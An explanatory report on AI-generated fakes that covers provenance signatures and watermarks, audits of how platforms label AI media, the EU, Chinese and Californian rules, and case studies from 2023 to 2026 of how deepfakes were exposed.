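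OpenAI also embeds SynthID and runs its own public checker for images and audio, which looks for both the watermark and Content Credentials. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

### What the signals prove

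A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed a certain file. It doesn't prove that what the file shows is true, and C2PA says its records shouldn't be read as a judgement about that. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene like any other, and it may also sign a photo of a good print or screen. People can use a signature, like a byline, to see whom to hold responsible, and its value depends on what they know about the signer.

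Finding a watermark proves only that a participating company's tool generated or altered the item, and the alteration may be trivial. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could have an AI tool make a tiny change and circulate that copy with the detector's result. A person incriminated by the photograph would then have a technical-looking argument for calling it fake, so watermarks can increase the liar's dividend as well as limit it.

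Failing to find either signal proves very little at present. Suppose that 5% of pictures are fake, that no fake carries a camera's signed record, and that 1% of genuine pictures do. A picture without a record then has a 5.05% chance of being fake, barely above the original 5%. If 95% of genuine pictures carried records, the chance would be 51%.

The actual share of genuine pictures with a record is certainly much closer to the first case. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to write Content Credentials. Nikon and Sony are members of the coalition, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign their pictures. But people still use older cameras and phones, and most existing photographs predate the standard.

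*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of ten popular AI tools and found that six attached valid Content Credentials. Three of those six also used SynthID watermarks. Three other tools attached a simpler, unsigned note that AI had made the file, and Luma added only a visible logo. A forger can avoid all of these signals by choosing a tool that adds none. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) reported that even OpenAI's Sora had a version for software developers that added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

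### How often platforms label AI media

Most people will never open a checking program, so the signals help them only if the platform reads them and displays a label. Several groups have tested whether platforms do this. In 2025 AI Forensics, a European research group, looked at AI-made posts in TikTok and Instagram search results. In October that year The Washington Post uploaded a single Sora video to eight platforms. All eight removed its Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

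The news publication Indicator ran a larger test the same month with 516 posts, and repeated it in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 realistic images and videos with the ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. They also searched for posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and identified the deepfakes by eye.

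| Audit | What it covered | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI-made posts in search results | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram (13 posts) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 test items on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
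| Rijsbosch and colleagues, test uploads | 59 uploads to four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, posts by others | 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects | 33% |

The test uploads should have been easy to label, because all but Luma's two files carried a signal that software could read. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. TikTok did not label either of OpenAI's files, although they carried signed records and a watermark.

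Comparisons over time are rough because the audits used different tools and devices. Instagram seems to have improved, since it labelled only 15 of 105 images in March but all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI in September. YouTube seems to have got worse, though on a much smaller sample. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March, but YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

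The lower figure for posts by other people is more worrying, because these posts had a median of 160,000 views. Some posters may have removed the signals on purpose. The 33% is based on only 14 labelled posts, and it covers only the deepfakes that three experienced researchers could recognise. Five posts that the researchers had examined at length and classed as unclear or showing no signs of AI turned out to have AI labels. If those labels were right, the platforms had caught fakes that the researchers could not identify.

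Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their test files and found that the platforms had stripped most of the attached records, but the Google and OpenAI checkers could still detect their watermarks. This is the best evidence in these audits for using a watermark and a signed record together.

Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. So a platform may have read the data even when it shows no label.

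### Whether people notice and understand labels

Labels can't help people who don't see them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in descriptions that take a click or two to open. A reporter for The Verge had never come across a label while browsing TikTok or YouTube normally, even on videos that were clearly AI-generated.

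The wording of a label also matters. Meta first labelled pictures "Made by AI", but changed this to "AI Info" after photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had edited in Photoshop, which attaches Content Credentials automatically. The new wording is more accurate but less informative, since it covers both retouched photographs and invented ones. *The New York Times* told its freelancers to avoid Photoshop 2027 because of the same problem.

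Research reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found both benefits and harms from labels. Labels can inform people that an item is AI-made and help against misinformation, and users want them. But they can also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images. Labels can also make misleading AI content without a label more believable, presumably because viewers take the missing label as a sign that the item is real. With two thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects unlabelled, this effect could do more harm than the labels prevent. Nobody has measured the net effect on a real platform.

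A video can still influence people who understand its label, as a deepfake confession did in experiments despite warnings. Some studies also found that people engage less with content marked as AI, which gives creators a reason not to label their own posts. Creators had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, and it requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this to viewers. Providers of generators already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to start marking output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The September audit therefore took place before the marking requirement covered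 these older tools.

The duties under Article 50 have gaps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity and exempt AI tools that only assist with standard editing. Platforms that merely carry other people's content have no duty under the article and are only "strongly encouraged" to preserve the marks. If a private person in Belgium generates a picture of a damaged bridge and posts it as a prank, the generator's maker must mark the picture, but the person may have no duty to label it, and Article 50 does not require the platform to keep the mark. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominent labels as one way to do so.

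The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how companies can meet these duties. It covers marking and labelling, and includes an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part on marking. A company that does not sign must show that it meets the law by other means.

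China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. Companies that generate content must add visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's data. A platform must look for the hidden label and tell users when it finds one. If it finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the item as suspected AI content. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels.

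Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free public detector. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file, which addresses the stage at which the flood picture lost its record. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer buyers a way to include such data.

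Early compliance with the detector rule was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all of the company's own test images.

### Privacy, exclusion and dependence on large companies

A signed record can reveal when, where and with what device someone took a picture, which may endanger a person filming the police in a dictatorship. C2PA responds that the system is voluntary and that people can leave information out. But protecting privacy can weaken security. Pixel phones keep the location outside the protected part of the file so that users can remove it later, which allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to change it. Programs don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because asking an authority about it can reveal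 which picture a person is looking at. The team argues that better engineering would avoid this trade-off. For example, a program could download a complete list of revoked certificates so that nobody learns which one the user needed to check.

Wendy Grossman argued in her net.wars column in 2024 that the process was too complex for the hundreds of millions of people who post pictures from their phones, and unworkable for bystanders filming news as it happens. Phones that sign automatically weaken the first objection, but only for people who can afford a new phone. While records are rare, nobody should hold a missing one against a picture. As they become common, a missing record will look more suspicious, by the arithmetic above, and the suspicion will fall on people with old phones and anyone whose platform stripped the record from the file. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University,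 described to The Washington Post a "potential dystopia" in which people distrust all media until someone authenticates it.

Grossman also objected to making a few companies, chiefly Adobe, the gatekeepers for billions of people. C2PA publishes its standard openly and says any certificate authority that meets its requirements can join the trusted list. Grossman preferred a project called HOPrS, which aims to let creators prove where their work came from without a central authority. Platforms would still have to agree to display its results.

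Watermarks create a stronger dependence on companies, because outsiders can read the signal only if the company that controls the detector lets them. A single platform's decisions matter too. Twitter belonged to the C2PA coalition until Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X. In the September 2026 test, X labelled a smaller share of the uploads than any of the other three platforms, and it does not say how it detects AI content.

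## Who caught the AI fakes of 2023 to 2026

Platforms leave many AI-made pictures unlabelled even when the file contains a signal that software could read, so others often have to expose the ones that deceive people. In the best-documented cases since 2023, viewers sometimes noticed something odd, but the proof usually came from other evidence.

### The false Pentagon explosion

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts posted a picture of black smoke beside a building and said it showed an explosion at the Pentagon. It spread widely just after the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m., according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer, *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. Russian state media repeated the claim. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly fell 0.3%, while gold and government bonds rose, as they often do when investors are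 frightened. Snopes is more cautious about whether the picture caused the fall, noting only that the market fell four minutes after one prominent account posted it.

The local fire department tweeted just before 10:30 that there had been no explosion at or near the Pentagon. PolitiFact says local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes, but if the picture began spreading widely at 9:30, the correction took closer to an hour. Reporters also had to check that the tweet was genuine, and a spokesman confirmed that it came from the department, according to Dogwood.

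Newser's *No, the Pentagon Didn't Blow Up Monday* describes Twitter users zooming in on small details that looked wrong, and experts cited such flaws when they concluded that AI had probably made the picture. But a fake picture doesn't prove that no explosion took place. The fire department could rule one out, and that mattered more to investors than how the picture was made.

### The Biden robocall and the Arup video call

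Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who alerted the authorities after hearing from people who had received the call. The next day the state attorney general's office warned that the voice appeared to be artificial. About a month later Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted that he had commissioned the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million.

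No outsider warned the engineering firm Arup that it was being defrauded. According to Hong Kong police, a finance employee in its office there received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but stopped worrying after joining a video call where all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud about a week later by checking with head office.

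The employee was right to be suspicious at first, and that suspicion came from the request rather than from anything visible. Seeing and hearing the others made the employee's judgement worse.

### News agencies and the war on Iran

In early 2026, fake images from Iran got past professional picture desks. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces them to SalamPix, an Iranian agency. SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to the databases of larger agencies, and newspapers and broadcasters took them from there. Kaptur explains that each agency relied on the one before it. German law encourages this through "agency privilege", a principle that generally lets news outlets trust material from agencies they work with.

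ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, was the first to act. In early March it removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures because it suspected that AI had altered some of them, and it warned the broadcaster RTL, which had used three of them. *Der Spiegel* asked a forensics company, Neuramancer, to examine five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*.

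The German broadcaster DW then searched its own coverage and found it had used SalamPix pictures too. Its fact-checkers enlarged several of them and found writing in no known script, bulging walls, a man in mismatched shoes and a hand with a piece missing. Picture editors at several organisations had missed these faults, though anyone could have seen them. DW receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day, and spending ten seconds on each would take almost 390 hours.

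Many agencies responded by blocking SalamPix altogether, much as Reuters had withdrawn all of Adnan Hajj's photographs. This was quicker than judging each picture, but probably removed genuine ones too.

### The satellite picture and the senator in hospital

The *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, posted before-and-after satellite pictures that supposedly showed US radar equipment destroyed at a base in Qatar. Taipei Times (2026) reported on 10 March, ten days into the war, that researchers had found the "after" picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, fact-checkers at the Australian Associated Press examined what appears to be the same pair. They traced the "before" picture to Google Maps, found Google's hidden watermark in the "after" picture, and noticed that the "after" picture showed buildings missing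 from the "before" one.

Missiles had hit the Qatar base, according to a news report that AAP cites, so the picture fitted what people already knew. The same was true of an AI picture of a girl and her puppy during Hurricane Helene in 2024, which fooled US senator Mike Lee. Domus' *Should we really be afraid of deepfakes?* suggests few people would have believed it if the hurricane had not been in the news.

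US senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. A picture that appeared to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, went viral on Reddit and X. Snopes established that it was fake by finding Google's SynthID watermark, which had survived repeated screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

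### How the cases compare with the older ones

| Case | Year | Audience | First doubter | Deciding evidence | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon explosion | 2023 | Twitter users, investors | Unclear; some users noticed odd details | Denial by local authorities | 20 minutes to an hour |
| Biden robocall | 2024 | New Hampshire voters | Unclear; a former party official raised the alarm | Investigation and the organiser's admission | A day for the warning, about a month for the admission |
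| Arup video call | 2024 | One finance employee | The employee, before the call | Answer from head office | About a week |
| SalamPix pictures | 2026 | News agencies, then their readers | Unclear; ANP acted first | Agencies' checks, forensic analysis | About two months for a picture from January |
| Satellite picture | 2026 | X users | Unclear; researchers and fact-checkers investigated | Original satellite picture and a watermark | At most about ten days |
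| McConnell in hospital | 2026 | Reddit and X users | Unclear | Watermark | Unclear |

The evidence that settles these cases has changed less than the technology. A denial from people who knew the facts ended the Pentagon scare, and Senator Tydings had tried the same defense in 1950. Kramer confessed, as the Cottingley cousins had. Watermarks are new. Like a confession, they help show where a fake came from, but they identify the company whose tool was used and not who used it.

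Fact-checkers can less often expose a fake by finding the original, because a fully generated picture has no earlier version. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked images, suggests this as one reason why fewer fact-checks of altered images now show an original. David Puente, an Italian fact-checker quoted in TPS-IL's *Fact-Checkers Battle AI-Generated Hoaxes with Fewer Tools, Greater Stakes* (2025), says that this makes finding the first source of a fake nearly impossible. In some cases it is still possible. In 2025 fact-checkers traced a video of a ruined Tel Aviv to a TikTok account that regularly posts AI scenes of destruction made as fantasy, according to EDMO, the European network that monitors disinformation.

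Fakes seem to be exposed faster now, with most of the recent cases resolved in days or weeks. But this comparison is biased towards recent fakes that were exposed quickly, because a fake from 2023 that takes 66 years to expose, as the Cottingley fairies did, would still be undetected.

### When looking and listening helped

In March 2026, Kate Atkinson of AAP examined a picture of wrapped bodies, supposedly taken after a strike on an Iranian school, and cited repeated details as evidence that it was fake (Atkinson 2026, *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*). Repetition also gave away the *Los Angeles Times* composite, and a viewer can point to it without claiming to be good at spotting AI in general. Fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* (2025) said that people were still better and quicker than AI tools at identifying deepfakes, though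 they worried that this would not last.

Other clues have become misleading. Malformed hands helped to expose the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest in 2023, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Later, an experienced fact-checker took a normal five-fingered hand as proof that an AI-generated image was authentic.

A visible fault in a picture can also mislead viewers about the event it shows. In one picture from the 2026 war, a US pilot who has just parachuted from a jet kneels in front of a Kuwaiti man. The pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP found a Google watermark. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the image as an authentic picture that somebody had "enhanced" with AI. A viewer who noticed the fingers might wrongly conclude that the encounter never happened.

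People can also reject a fake for reasons that have little to do with the recording. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to an audio clip posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. Of the 106 most-liked comments that Mohamed analysed, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. This looks like a very good result, but the reasons behind the distrust were mixed:

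| Theme in distrustful comments | Share |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the person who posted it | 37% |
| Factual inconsistencies | 19.2% |
| Belief in the recording but not in the account given of it | 16.4% |
| Support for al-Burhan | 15.1% |
| AI | 10.3% |

About a sixth of the themes came from comments that accepted the fake recording as real and disputed only what it meant. Someone who dismisses a clip because an opponent posted it will dismiss a genuine clip for the same reason. The comments are also weak evidence of what people believed, since they were the most popular ones and people may write what suits their side.

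A label doesn't solve this if people drop it. Mohamed also describes a recording of Hemedti, Sudan's paramilitary leader, that members of the public had made with AI. Its origin was public, but others shared it as genuine, and national television helped spread it.

### What fact-checkers rely on

The Brazilian organisation Lupa collected 1,294 AI-related fact-checks from around the world, including 160 from 2023, 578 from 2025 and another 205 by March 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*). These figures show how often fact-checkers dealt with AI, but not how they settled each case. *AI-Generated Misinformation* (Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu, 2025), a smaller study of 136 fact-checks from Brazil, Germany and Britain, found that detection methods differed between the countries.

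Eleven checks from 2026 give a more detailed, though very rough, picture. Six are by the American site Lead Stories, including *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026), about a fake image of the German chancellor with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes another, by VerificaRTVE, a team at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, of an image that the Iranian embassy in Austria had published.

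| Picture | Checked by | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| McConnell in hospital | Snopes | Watermark |
| Damaged US base | AAP | Watermark and the original |
| Blood-spattered schoolbag | VerificaRTVE | Watermark |
| Merz with Epstein | Lead Stories | Watermark; document numbers matched no official record |
| Caitlyn Jenner | Lead Stories | Watermark |
| Netanyahu at a whiteboard | Lead Stories | Online tool that identified OpenAI as the source |
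| Putin's selfie with other leaders | Lead Stories | Three detectors |
| Trump, Xi and others drinking a toast | Lead Stories | Detectors |
| US troops shooting "reptilians" | Lead Stories | Three online tools |
| Bodies after a school strike | Atkinson | Repeated details |
| Captured US soldiers | PolitiFact | Logo of Google's Gemini left in the corner |

Watermarks were the main evidence in five of the eleven cases, detectors or similar tools in three, and something visible in two. The remaining case rested on the tool that identified OpenAI. No case rested mainly on an official denial, and Content Credentials were not cited as the evidence in any. Source tracing supplied part of the answer in one case, the damaged base.

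Eleven cases are far too few to give reliable percentages, and six came from one outlet. The list is also skewed towards fakes made with Google's or OpenAI's tools that still had their watermark. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), OpenAI's checker found a watermark in 36 AI-generated images and in none of the genuine ones. Most of the AI images had no watermark, so a fact-checker who relied on watermarks alone would have missed them.

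The three verdicts based on detectors are weaker evidence, but Lead Stories supported them with other checks. For example, it found no credible news organisation using Putin's selfie, even though a Russian embassy had posted it.

X's Community Notes are a much larger source. Chrysidis and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 of them and found that about 61% of the notes on AI-generated images mentioned AI. That doesn't show how the writers identified the images, so the 61% can't be credited to any particular method. Notes that didn't mention AI may have relied on context or on faults in the picture. One note compared a supposed photograph of a building with satellite images of the place.

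Notes also arrive late, with a median wait of 11.7 hours for the first note on an AI image and 9.4 hours for the first on a genuine picture with a false caption. Most AI images that received notes never got one that enough raters agreed on. AI images were also 1.56 times as common among the most viral posts as among all the image posts in the collection. False captions remain the bigger problem, accounting for 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the misleading videos in the collection, and looking for signs of AI would not help with these.

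### Calls, payments and intimate images

Fact-checkers can only examine what somebody shows them. A cloned voice on the phone reaches one person, who has to decide within minutes and may never have a recording to send to an expert. Shirin Anlen of WITNESS told GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* that AI audio appears to be the easiest kind of fake to make and the hardest to detect. WITNESS tested a rapid response service with about 40 experts, but they analysed only dozens of suspicious clips.

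Companies therefore use call-back rules. When a request arrives to pay money or change bank details, an employee must contact the requester through a number already on file, not one given in the message. A more convincing fake doesn't weaken this check, because the fraudster doesn't control the number on file. The rule would have helped at Arup if the employee had called head office before the transfers rather than after. It fails if staff can skip it for urgent or secret requests, which are the kind fraudsters make.

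Seeing several colleagues on the call was a much weaker check, because the fraudsters controlled all of them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about pictures in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. A generator can keep the same face or document consistent across many images, so that consistency is poor evidence that any of them is real. Wu, Li and colleagues recommend checking the source, such as the bank's transaction record instead of a screenshot of a payment.

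Payment delays give people time to discover a mistake. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. At Arup, where the fraud took about a week to discover, a hold that long might have ended too soon unless the bank had also asked the company about the payments. Delays also hold up genuine payments, so banks can't delay every payment.

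Intimate-image abuse is different because exposing the fake doesn't undo the harm. The person in the picture already knows it is false, and viewers who also know can still use it to humiliate them, so victims need removal more than detection. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' posts to remove such intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims still have to find the pictures first, and the requirement doesn't cover copies sent by email.

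Another approach is to hold the companies that make the tools responsible. Wu and colleagues report that Canada's privacy commissioner found violations of consent in sexualised deepfakes that people made with Grok.

Platforms do much of their moderation without waiting for complaints. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) examined the explanations that platforms must file in the EU when they restrict content. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million explanations for items classed as synthetic media, 98% of them for action taken on their own initiative. The figure doesn't show how many items were intimate images, or whether they were restricted for being synthetic. It also provides little information about private messages, where a victim's classmates or colleagues may see such images.

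### The fakes nobody has counted

Fact-checkers are more likely to examine posts that are popular, political and possible to settle. In Lupa's collection, more than half of the checks were in English (427), Spanish (198) or Portuguese (111), which may reflect where fact-checkers work more than where fakes circulate. The rise from 160 to 578 could also partly reflect fact-checkers' growing interest in AI.

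Inconclusive checks are harder to find. *AMMeBa* suggests that fact-checkers may often leave unsuccessful image searches out of their articles, and they could do the same when detectors disagree. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), which drew 2,884 images from fact-checks published on the web, does mention cases in which the fact-checker could not reach a firm verdict.

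The largest gap in this record is the fakes that people still believe. After the SalamPix affair, DW looked through the agency's older pictures and found one of a protest supposedly held in Mahabad, Iran, in November 2022. It showed deformed hands, a distorted face and windows that didn't line up. If an agency distributed it at the time, it went unchallenged for more than three years. DW examined it only because newer pictures from the same supplier had already aroused suspicion.
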